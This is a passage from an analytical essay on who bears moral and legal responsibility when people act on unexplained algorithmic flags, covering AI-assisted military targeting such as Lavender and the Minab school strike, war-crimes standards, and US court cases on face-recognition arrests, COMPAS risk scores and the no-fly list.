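A reviewer who acts on a flag without knowing it is wrong is not excused if her ignorance is her own fault. Holly Smith, in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), gives the example of a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen because he has not read a recent article about the danger. He means well and does not know the risk, so if he is to blame, it is for failing to keep up with his journals.

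The reviewer's excuse is weaker in one respect, because she can see that her screen shows no reasons, whereas the doctor did not realise that he was missing anything. According to *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, people who act responsibly must assess whether a computer system deserves their trust rather than assume that its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. A reviewer who accepts an unexplained flag without making this assessment knowingly risks someone else's liberty or life.

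How much an operator is to blame for acting on a mistaken flag depends on what else she could have done. If she had access to the information behind the flag, as Lavender's analysts reportedly did, and had time to check it but didn't, she has a poor excuse. If her superiors gave her a false accuracy figure or forbade her to look further, most of the fault is theirs.

In an emergency, it may be right to act on a flag without reasons. A guard who has ten seconds to react to a bomb warning may have to do so, and Thomson allows for this because she also counts what people stand to lose by failing to act on something true. Bombing a man at home is much harder to defend on the same grounds, unless waiting another hour would put somebody in danger.

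### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that the reviewer takes blame that belongs to other people. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator can likewise absorb the blame for an accident and protect the reputation of a system she had little control over.

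One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the valve was shut, and they received much of the blame afterwards. A reviewer makes a similar mistake when she treats a high score as a fact about a person, and the people who designed her screen may have made that mistake very easy.

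A human can be present without being in control, so diplomats and campaigners often call for "meaningful human control" of weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first, tracking, requires the system, including the people who work with it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons and the facts that bear on them. For instance, if the aim is to attack only fighters, the system should not attack a man once he stops being a fighter. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

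A reviewer who sees flags without reasons may do nothing to satisfy either condition. She can't respond to a fact she never sees, and she may not know how the system works. But control does not have to rest with her. A commander who understood the system, limited its use and made sure that somebody corroborated every flag could satisfy both.

### A reviewer, a commander and a developer

In an invented case, an army's system gives a man a score of 82 because of calls made from his phone. He got the phone a month earlier from his cousin, who is a fighter. A reviewer accepts the flag, and an aircraft kills the man at home.

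| Person | What they did | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Accepted the flag after eight minutes without checking who used the phone | That phones often change hands and that her screen showed no reasons |
| Commander | Set a quota of 60 accepted flags per eight-hour shift and lowered the threshold from 90 to 80 to fill it | That tests had covered only scores above 90 and that checking a phone's user took half an hour |
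| Developer | Designed a screen that left out the reasons, although the system stored them | That the tests had not covered phones that changed hands, as the manual stated |

The commander deserves the most blame because he could have changed both the quota and the threshold, and he knew enough to see the danger. At half an hour per check, the reviewer could check at most 16 flags in a shift, so his quota of 60 guaranteed that she would accept most of them unchecked. Although he could not have predicted this man's death, he made such deaths likely, so there is no responsibility gap. Whether he also committed a war crime depends on what the law requires about intent.

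The reviewer bears less of the blame, but still some, because she knew what was missing and could have checked some of the flags, refused the others or reported that the quota made proper checks impossible. If she had protested and the commander had overruled her, she would have a better excuse, but she would still have accepted the flag.

The developer could easily have shown her that the score came from a phone, which might have prompted her to ask who was using it. The warning in the manual counts in the developer's favour, but only a little if reviewers never saw the manual. Even if the developer had known about the problem and hidden it, the commander would not necessarily be less to blame, because two people can each be fully to blame for the same death.

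The arrangement fails the tracking condition, because neither the system nor the hurried reviewer could respond to the fact that the phone had a new owner. The outcome can still be traced to the commander, who understood the risk. But an investigator would find the reviewer's name beside the approval in the system's log, and no record of the quota. If the army punished her and left the quota in place, she would be the army's moral crumple zone, even though she was partly at fault.

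Suppose instead that the commander sets no quota and keeps the threshold at 90, the man scores 93, and the screen shows the reasons. The reviewer spends an hour on the flag and finds an informant, reliable in the past, who independently names the man as a fighter. The informant has confused him with his cousin. The army still kills an innocent man, but perhaps nobody deserves blame for it. The army would still owe his family an explanation, which in this case it could give.

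## Who answers in law when a flag leads to an unlawful killing?

A commander whose quota rules out careful checks is morally to blame for the innocent people his unit kills, but a court might still acquit him. It would have to decide whether the attack broke the laws of war and, if so, whether he had the state of mind that makes the breach a crime. Gabor Rona draws this distinction in Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), noting that war crimes are only some of the violations of the laws of war.

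### What an attacker must do

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it, but much of it binds them as customary law, which develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, considers Articles 51(2) and 52(1) binding on all three states. These articles contain the rule of distinction, which forbids aiming attacks at civilians or civilian objects.

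An army may attack a fighter in an armed group even when he is at home, but it may attack a civilian only while he is taking a direct part in the fighting. A system that looks for people affiliated with Hamas could therefore correctly flag a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry whom it would be unlawful to attack.

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat him as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for schools, homes and other buildings that normally serve civilians. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain joined the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available. The Pentagon used to deny that customary law contained such a presumption. Kumar (2026) notes in *Was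 the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the Pentagon's manual has recognised since 2023 a duty to presume that people are protected "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". A flag is a kind of information, so this wording doesn't settle whether a flag alone could overcome the presumption.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, given the time, information and equipment available.

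Verification also affects proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. If the man in the house is not a fighter, killing him brings no military advantage to weigh against the deaths of his family, but an officer who trusts the flag will assume that it does.

### Can a reviewer with a bare flag comply?

Suppose the reviewer of record 40-2291 works for an army at war and must decide whether it may attack this person. To judge how much doubt remains, she would need either facts about him or a reliable figure for how often scores of 87 are correct, and the flag alone gives her neither. If she knew that 90 per cent of such flags were correct, she would know there was a one in ten chance that he was a civilian, but no treaty or court has established whether that chance is too high for a lawful attack.

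Article 57 does not mention reasons, and on a permissive reading she may still be able to comply with it. Michael Schmitt, a law professor and former US Air Force lawyer, took broadly this approach to Lavender in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). On this reading, a flag is one piece of intelligence among others, and the test is whether a reasonable commander would have attacked with the same information and time. Soldiers have always acted on reports whose basis they could not see, such as a tip from an informant whose identity another agency protects.

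This reading is less lenient than it may sound. A reasonable officer would want to know how often the source of a flag has been right, and about what, just as she would with an informant. An attack based on a flag and an independent human source is therefore much easier to defend than one based on a flag and a man's voice. Schmitt himself was among more than 100 experts who, Kumar reports, signed a letter in April 2026 concluding that the Minab strike probably broke the law.

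Other lawyers want more than reasonableness at the moment of approval. Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), warn that these systems can erode the human judgement on which the duty to take precautions depends. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that software may inform a legal judgement about an attack but may not replace it. Natali Gbele, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), extends the duty to verify the target to cover the system as well. She argues that a commander does not comply merely by putting a human in charge of the decision if that human relies on information from an opaque or poorly validated system.

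Prosecutors who examined NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets, which supports Gbele. A commander who adopts software without learning what its makers tested it on, or how old its data is, has hardly done that. But validation is a matter of degree, and an army that had tested a system on people like those it now flags, in conditions like those of the present war, would have done much of what the law requires, even on the strict reading. The reviewer would still have to check whatever she could about the man himself.

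Much therefore depends on which checks are feasible, and armies partly control that. McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026), in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, warn that AI is making attacks too fast for human oversight to keep up with. A commander might answer that there was no time to check so many flags. This may be a good answer in the middle of a battle, because military needs count in deciding what is feasible, but it is a poor one when the target is asleep at home, because the army could attack fewer people.

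If the Israeli army stopped requiring a second human source when the war began, as the Washington Post's sources said, then that check was feasible before then. The war may have made a second source harder to get, but that would not explain attacks with no corroboration at all.

### What a prosecutor must prove

A breach of these rules does not by itself make anyone a criminal. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Under Article 30, the accused must generally have acted with intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the *Bemba* case in 2009, ICC judges interpreted that phrase to mean virtual certainty and held that recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustified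 risk, is not enough.

A reviewer who accepts a flag with 90 per cent precision is far from virtual certainty that the flagged man is a civilian. But if she accepts 50 such flags in a day, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one per cent. She can be practically certain that she has approved an attack on at least one civilian. A commander who approves a list of thousands can be even more certain.

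A court probably would not add the attacks together in this way, because prosecutors normally have to prove intent for each attack. A defence lawyer would also point out that every commander in a long war knows some civilians will die, and that the law tolerates this within limits. But that tolerance covers civilians killed beside a target. A wrongly flagged man is himself the target, and the rule against attacking civilians does not allow any percentage of targets to be civilians.

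An older line of cases is less favourable to the accused. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that shelled and sniped at civilians during the siege of Sarajevo. In 2003, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in his case that a "perpetrator who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully", though mere negligence was not enough. If the victim's status was in doubt, the judges said, the prosecution had to show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant.

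Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, cites other support for the view that recklessness is enough to convict. The jurist Antonio Cassese thought a court could convict someone who shelled a town at a high and unjustifiable risk to civilians, even without wanting to kill them. W.J. Fenrick, a former prosecutor at the tribunal, said that "wilful" covered intention and "a high degree of recklessness". But Galić's forces attacked civilians over many months, so the case offers little guidance on an analyst who honestly mistook one man for another. US military lawyers also generally take "willfully" to mean deliberately.

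The difference matters most for reviewers who know that they are guessing:

| What the reviewer believes | Under Article 30, as in *Bemba* | Under *Galić* |
|---|---|---|
| He is a civilian | Guilty | Guilty |
| He may well be a civilian, but she approves anyway | Probably not guilty | Guilty if the risk was high and unjustified |
| He is a fighter, though she carelessly failed to check | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
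| He is a fighter, after a proper check | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Marta Bo examined the same problem for autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021). People who deploy such weapons may accept a risk to civilians without intending to hit any, so the chance of convicting them depends heavily on whether the law counts accepting a risk as intent. Reviewers who receive a flag without reasons are in a similar position, though they do approve each attack.

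Article 32 of the Rome Statute excuses a mistake of fact only if it means that the accused lacked the required state of mind. If a crime requires knowledge that the target is a civilian, even a foolish belief that he is a fighter excuses the reviewer. If recklessness is enough, the belief helps her less, because she can believe that he is probably a fighter and still know that the risk of error is far too high. A reviewer who has heard colleagues complain about phones changing hands, and who stops asking who is using them, would find it especially hard to claim that she was merely mistaken.

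### The reviewer's and the commander's liability

Although the reviewer is the easiest person to identify, she is often the hardest to convict, especially if her superiors told her to trust the system. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, an order excuses a soldier only if she had a legal duty to obey it, she did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. An instruction to trust a tested system would seldom look manifestly unlawful to a junior analyst, though an instruction to approve every adult male as a target might.

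A commander can be guilty through his own decisions, for example if he orders attacks on everyone scored above a threshold, knowing that this includes many civilians. He can also be liable for his subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. In Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, Joseph Orenstein writes that the article requires a commander to have known of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it, but that is the test for civilian superiors.

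The lower bar may help a prosecutor less than it seems to, because command responsibility requires an underlying crime. If every reviewer honestly believed the flags, the subordinates may have committed none. A commander who keeps his staff ignorant of the error rate can thus make them innocent and weaken the case against himself. The prosecutor would then have to prove the commander's own intent.

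American military law has no list of war crimes, so prosecutors must use ordinary offences such as murder, which fit targeting decisions badly. Orenstein thinks the more realistic charge is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. A prosecutor would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a civilian. Dereliction is a far lesser offence than murder, and the charge doesn't apply to civilian officials or company staff.

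### Why the state can be responsible when nobody is guilty

A state is responsible for a wrong if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do and requires it to pay compensation where the case demands. Neither rule requires proof that a particular officer had a guilty mind.

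When an organisation spreads its knowledge among many people, the state can fail to do "everything feasible" even if each of them did a passable job. Suppose one analyst records that a flagged phone has a new owner, another trains the system on the old records, and a reviewer approves the attack. Neither the first analyst, who did not order the attack, nor the reviewer, who did not know about the new owner, is likely to be guilty of a war crime. But the state collected the information, failed to pass it on and carried out the attack.

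Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake protects the state as well. Orenstein describes distinction as an objective duty, which an attack on a civilian object breaches on its face, but notes that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief as enough. On the American view, a state that checked properly and was still deceived would have broken no rule. If it had not checked properly, it would be responsible on either view.

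Getting a remedy is harder. State immunity usually blocks victims from suing a foreign government in their own courts, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case against a state only with that state's consent. Governments often prefer to pay without admitting wrongdoing. In 1996, for instance, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner.

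### The supplier

The laws of war place the duty to verify on the attacker, so a company that sells a targeting system does not breach Article 57 when a customer misuses it. The ICC cannot prosecute the company either, because it tries only people. An executive or engineer could be guilty of assisting a war crime, but Article 25 of the Rome Statute requires that they helped *for the purpose of* facilitating it, and a vendor who simply wants to be paid will rarely have that purpose.

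Other courts have accepted proof of knowledge instead of purpose. In 1946, a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch and his deputy to death for supplying the gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz, knowing that the SS used it to kill people. It acquitted the firm's technician, who had no influence over the supply. The case differs greatly from supplying software that sometimes names the wrong man, but it might be relevant to an executive who learned that an army was using the software to choose civilians as targets and kept providing support.

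Negligent design is a more likely complaint, but in the United States contractors have a strong defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a military supplier from claims over a faulty design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. A supplier that disclosed its system's error rate and the gaps in its testing would therefore have a much stronger defence than one that hid them, and responsibility would move to the army that used the system despite the warning.

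States have their own duty under Article 36 of the Protocol to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare. Gbele notes a debate over whether this duty covers systems that only advise.

### Did the Minab strike break the law?

At Minab, the wrong entry described a building, not a person, so the presumption in Article 52(3) applies instead of the one in Article 50. The duty to verify is the same. Boothby concludes that the attack appears to have breached both rules of distinction if the school had no military use. Amnesty International (2026) calls the apparent reliance on outdated intelligence a serious violation of the duty to take precautions.

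The case on precautions is strong. Orenstein accepts that feasibility depends on time and resources, but this was a fixed site that the United States could observe freely. Gbele cites Marko Milanovic's argument that if journalists could identify the school from public sources, it is hard to believe that military staff could not. Military lawyers also reviewed targets, but Orenstein points out that a lawyer who receives only the old classification cannot discover that it is wrong. That lawyer is in much the same position as a reviewer who receives a flag without reasons.

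Orenstein adds that staff may have had a chance to cancel the later missiles if they could see what the first one had hit, and that programming all the missiles in advance, with no pause to reassess, could itself breach the duty of constant care.

A reply to the experts' letter in Just Security is more cautious. It accepts that relying on the old intelligence was "perhaps" unreasonable, but maintains that only a fuller inquiry could establish this. That is a fair point, since nobody outside the Pentagon knows what the staff saw. But using seven-year-old imagery of a building in a town, on the planned first day of a war, needs a good explanation, and the government has not published one. Charlie Trumbull makes a broader case for patience in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), arguing that this body of law cannot provide the immediate clarity that the public wants after civilians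 die.

### Was it a war crime?

In report A/HRC/63/61, published on 17 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission thought the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target went beyond negligence. It believed the United States had struck the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission acknowledged that the United States had not answered the mission's requests for information or fully disclosed its own inquiry.

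Lawyers who oppose the war have criticized the finding. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) is harsher, although its author has "no doubt" that both the United States and Israel committed war crimes during the conflict.

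The mission's charge of launching an indiscriminate attack faces two difficulties. First, the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. The Protocol does count an attack as indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, and a school is not one, but it may be more natural to call this a direct attack on a civilian object, which requires intent under the Rome Statute. Second, the Statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, so the charge depends on customary law, where the Red Cross does list one.

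The other difficulty is that the mission's published conclusion is about the United States, while a criminal court would need a particular person who knew of the risk and went ahead. As a state, the United States arguably did know, since an American analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, and that helps to show that it failed in its duty.

Bo thinks that such a person would have trouble pleading a mistake. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), she says that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She argues that the failure at Minab was so apparent that it would be difficult to claim that those responsible did not at least accept the risk. This conclusion seems too quick, because the error is apparent to anyone who looks at a recent picture,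 but the people who prepared the target may never have looked at one. Orenstein concludes nearly the opposite, that a prosecution under the Rome Statute would probably fail because nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a school.

The disagreement is partly about the mental standard and partly about what the staff's screens showed about the age of the data, which an investigator could establish. Bo notes that targeting platforms can mark old data and prompt users to verify it. If an officer saw such a warning and dismissed it without checking, the case for recklessness would be fairly strong. If the entry appeared without a date, like a bare flag, he was more likely careless than reckless, and the people who configured the display would bear more responsibility. Bo considers failure to configure it properly to be itself a breach of the duty to take precautions. Military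 planners choose which datasets the platform uses, so on her account the military would be responsible for this breach before the supplier.

Kumar looks higher up the chain of command. She cites a ProPublica investigation, which reported that the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled 90 per cent of the teams set up to reduce civilian harm, and she sees this as possible evidence of systematic recklessness. Such recklessness would support a finding against the state, but to convict Hegseth or anyone else, a prosecutor would still have to connect the cuts to this strike and show that the defendant had foreseen something like it.

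In *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examine whether the strike violated the laws of war. They then address American accountability separately, in *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. That order makes sense because the evidence of a violation is already much stronger than the evidence against any individual.

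### Who could bring a case over Minab?

The UN mission cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Its findings are not binding, though AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) notes that international courts could eventually use them. The ICC is an unlikely venue because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. It could take up Minab only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case. But the court treats Palestine as a member, so it could in principle try someone over strikes in Gaza based on Lavender.

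As a state, the United States must investigate credible allegations of war crimes by its own forces and prosecute where appropriate. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* adds that a government responsible for a violation owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. The Pentagon opened an administrative inquiry under a general from outside the chain of command. Kumar doubts that such an inquiry will consider war crimes, because earlier ones focused on whether troops had followed their rules of engagement. After American aircraft repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. It decided that this was not a war crime, because the label was "typically reserved for intentional acts", and imposed only minor discipline.

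## Who answers in law when a flag leads to a wrongful arrest or restriction?

The family of someone killed in a foreign air strike seldom gets a hearing in court. Someone barred from flying or wrongly arrested has a better chance, at least in the United States and Europe, where judges have begun to rule on how much evidence an officer needs besides a machine's output.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To arrest someone, an officer needs probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe the suspect committed a crime. A brief stop requires only reasonable suspicion, a standard the US Supreme Court set in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, had watched two men walk past the same shop window about a dozen times and peer in. He thought they were planning a robbery, searched them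 and found two revolvers. The court upheld the search because McFadden could point to "specific and articulable facts" rather than a hunch.

The reviewer of record 40-2291 could state only that the score was 87. Whether that would justify a stop depends on how far a court would trust a source that identifies a suspect without giving reasons. American courts have had to decide this about both people and dogs.

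### An anonymous caller and a trained dog

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young black man in a plaid shirt, standing at a particular bus stop, was carrying a gun. Officers found a 15-year-old who fitted the description, frisked him and took a gun from his pocket. The court still held the frisk unlawful, because the police did not know who the caller was or how he knew about the gun. The court said the accurate description only helped officers find the person the caller meant, and that a tip must also be "reliable in its assertion of illegality".

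In *Florida v. Harris* (2013, reproduced by FindLaw), a drug-detection dog called Aldo alerted at the door of Clayton Harris's truck. The officer searched the truck and found ingredients for methamphetamine, but none of the drugs Aldo could detect. Florida's highest court wanted to see records of how often Aldo had been wrong on patrol. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that demand. It held that good results in controlled tests, where the testers know which cars contain drugs, can be enough to justify a search, as long as the defendant can challenge those results.

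An unexplained alert can therefore be lawful grounds for a search. A bare flag from an untested system is like the anonymous call. It may lead the police to the right man, but it gives them no grounds for thinking he did something wrong. Courts have more reason to treat a tested system like Aldo, and face recognition software can at least be tested in the same way, as the British tests on volunteers showed. But this kind of test requires the tester to know the right answer beforehand, as a trainer knows where he hid the drugs. A forecast like Chicago's can't pass it because nobody knows beforehand who will commit murder.

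Good test results can also mislead a judge who ignores the base rate. Even a dog that seldom errs will be wrong about most of its alerts if it searches a car park where hardly any cars contain drugs. Aldo, by contrast, sniffed one truck, whose driver was already shaking and breathing fast. Face recognition is more like the car park search, because the software compares a picture with a huge number of people whom nobody suspects. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for Robert Williams against Detroit, quotes the city's former police chief as saying that the technology by itself would misidentify people "96 percent of the time". No court would accept a dog with that record, though the figure sounds like a rough guess rather than a measurement.

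The stakes differ too. Aldo's alert led to a search of a truck, which the officer could finish in minutes, and he made the arrest because of what he found there. When police arrest a man on a face match, he goes to jail before anyone has looked for other evidence.

### Is accuracy enough?

In *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* (2012), the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson compared computer forecasts to tips, profiles and high-crime areas. Courts let all of these contribute to suspicion but seldom let one of them justify a stop alone, and Ferguson expected courts to treat forecasts the same way. In *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015), he argued that the law of stops assumes an officer who knows nothing about the stranger in front of him. Once the officer can look the stranger up, ordinary behaviour starts to seem suspicious. An officer might stop a man with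 a high score for lingering outside a jeweller's but would not stop another man doing the same. Ferguson also saw that data could clear people, and a rule requiring officers to consider favourable facts too would improve on record 40-2291.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues in "Plausible Cause" (2017) that an official should have to explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing, even if the tool that flagged the person is highly accurate. The explanation lets a judge consider values other than accuracy. For example, a judge might find it unacceptable to search people because they are poor, even if poverty accurately predicted what the police would find.

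*Harris* is awkward for this view, since the drug dog, Aldo, gave no reasons for alerting. But everyone knows roughly why a drug dog alerts: it smells something. The court could therefore discuss innocent explanations, such as an odour that lingers after the drugs have gone. A judge who saw only a score of 87 wouldn't know which innocent explanations to consider. Brennan-Marquez's requirement therefore seems right for flags that come without reasons, even if it is too strict as a general rule about evidence.

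### Flags that never reach the judge

Police can sometimes avoid the question of legal responsibility for a flag by stopping the driver for a traffic offence. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), such a stop is lawful whatever the officer's real motive. The Techdirt writer Cushing, quoting the news site 404 Media, describes US Border Patrol units that analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers "not suspected of any specific crime". If an officer follows such a driver until the driver changes lanes without signalling, the traffic offence justifies the stop and the flag need not come up in court.

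Criminal Legal News warns that when a defence lawyer sees the file, the case may rest on evidence the police found later, with no sign of the algorithm that led them to the defendant. *Harris* guarantees defendants the right to challenge a dog's reliability, but they could not use that right if they never learned that the police had used a dog.

Prosecutors in Cleveland ran into trouble over this kind of silence. According to the ACLU of Ohio, police investigating a murder obtained a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home without telling the judge that they had relied on face recognition. The trial judge threw out the evidence they found, and prosecutors appealed. The maker of the software, Clearview AI, itself attaches a disclaimer to its results. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* compares a match to "another anonymous eyewitness", which puts it firmly on the side of the caller in *J.L.*

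Software may also produce the reasons an officer gives. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that an Arizona judge found no probable cause to hold a drink-driving suspect after learning that the arresting officer had used an AI tool to formulate the report. The tool had not flagged anyone, but the same problem would arise with any rationale that a machine drafts for an officer to sign, because its reasons may not be the ones the officer acted on.

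### Arrests on a face match

The clearest ruling so far came in November 2026. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Judge Chad Meredith let Osorio's claim against the detective, Ryan Kilmer, go ahead, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

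Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling doesn't establish what he did, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Other courts also need not follow the ruling, because it is one trial judge's decision. But its principle is close to the one in *J.L.*, so other judges could adopt it without departing far from existing law.

Much will depend on what counts as corroboration. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff after a face search and a photo line-up, and she sued the detective. After a hearing in April 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ended her suit without a trial in its *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*. The ACLU (2024) had argued in a brief that a witness identification is inherently suggestive when it depends solely on the result of a face search.

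Detroit had meanwhile accepted much of that argument in its settlement with Robert Williams. Under the June 2024 agreement, its police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face match, or because of a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They may not hold a line-up based on a match unless independent and reliable evidence already links the person to the crime. Detroit thus now forbids a practice for which Woodruff could not hold the detective liable. The police must also train officers in the risks of the technology and review the cases since 2017 in which they used it to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years. The agreement binds only Detroit, but it sets out more exactly than any other rule in the United States what must accompany this kind of flag.

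### Secret scores in the courtroom

Judges have been more tolerant of the risk scores they use themselves. *State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned a Wisconsin judge who had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing scores from a program called COMPAS, which rated him a high risk for reoffending. The company that made COMPAS would not disclose how it weighed its factors because it considered this a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores without knowing how they were calculated.

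The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It pointed out that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required future reports to carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies suggest the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

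The warnings probably do little, because a judge who reads that a score may be biased still does not know how much to discount it. The ruling is also hard to apply to police flags. Loomis had pleaded guilty, had a lawyer and knew that the score existed, and usually none of this is true of someone whom police pick from a list. It would also be odd to allow police to jail an innocent person on the basis of a score alone when a court may not use one to determine how long a convicted person stays in prison.

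### The no-fly list

Under American law, being on a list may not in itself violate a person's rights. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police in Louisville had sent shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included Edward Davis, who had been charged but never convicted. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone was not a loss of liberty that entitled him to a fair procedure. A person generally has to show that the government also took away something else, which helps explain why few people have successfully challenged predictive police lists in court.

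People on the no-fly list can show that they have been restricted, because they can no longer board a plane. Officials, not machines, choose the names, but for years the travellers were given even less explanation than a reviewer who gets an AI flag without reasons. They discovered the ban at the airport, and if they complained, the government would not confirm that they were on the list. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon held that this violated the constitutional right to due process. She ordered the government to tell the 13 plaintiffs whether they were on the list and, if they were, to give them enough unclassified information to respond.

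The government changed its procedure, and American citizens and residents can now learn whether they are listed and may receive a summary of the reasons. Several of the plaintiffs objected that the summaries left out much of the evidence, but they lost in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), when a federal appeals court accepted that national security justified withholding some of it. The government had acknowledged during the litigation that the list relies on "predictive assessments" of what people might do. A traveller can use a summary to dispute the facts behind a prediction, but he cannot disprove the prediction itself, just as Robert McDaniel could not in Chicago.

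After *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), an agency cannot count on avoiding a ruling by removing a flag once the person flagged has sued. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents had offered to take him off the No Fly List if he became an informant. After he sued, the government removed him, promised not to relist him based on the information it then had, and asked the court to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to continue because the government had not shown that it would not do the same thing to him again.

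### Who pays for a wrongful arrest?

Americans who sue over an arrest by local police usually rely on Section 1983, an 1871 federal law that allows claims against state and local officials who violate constitutional rights. Officers can respond with qualified immunity, which protects them unless they broke a rule that earlier cases had clearly established. This puts the first people harmed by a new technology at a disadvantage, because no earlier case will resemble theirs. Kilmer argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Meredith rejected the defence at this stage of the case, though Kilmer may be able to raise it again once the facts are known.

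Many of these arrests follow a warrant, which gives the officer more protection because a judge approved it. ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026), an opinion site, cites the two main limits on that protection. Under *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), an officer loses immunity if no reasonably competent officer could have thought the evidence sufficient. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a court reexamines a warrant if the officer deliberately or recklessly misled the judge who issued it.

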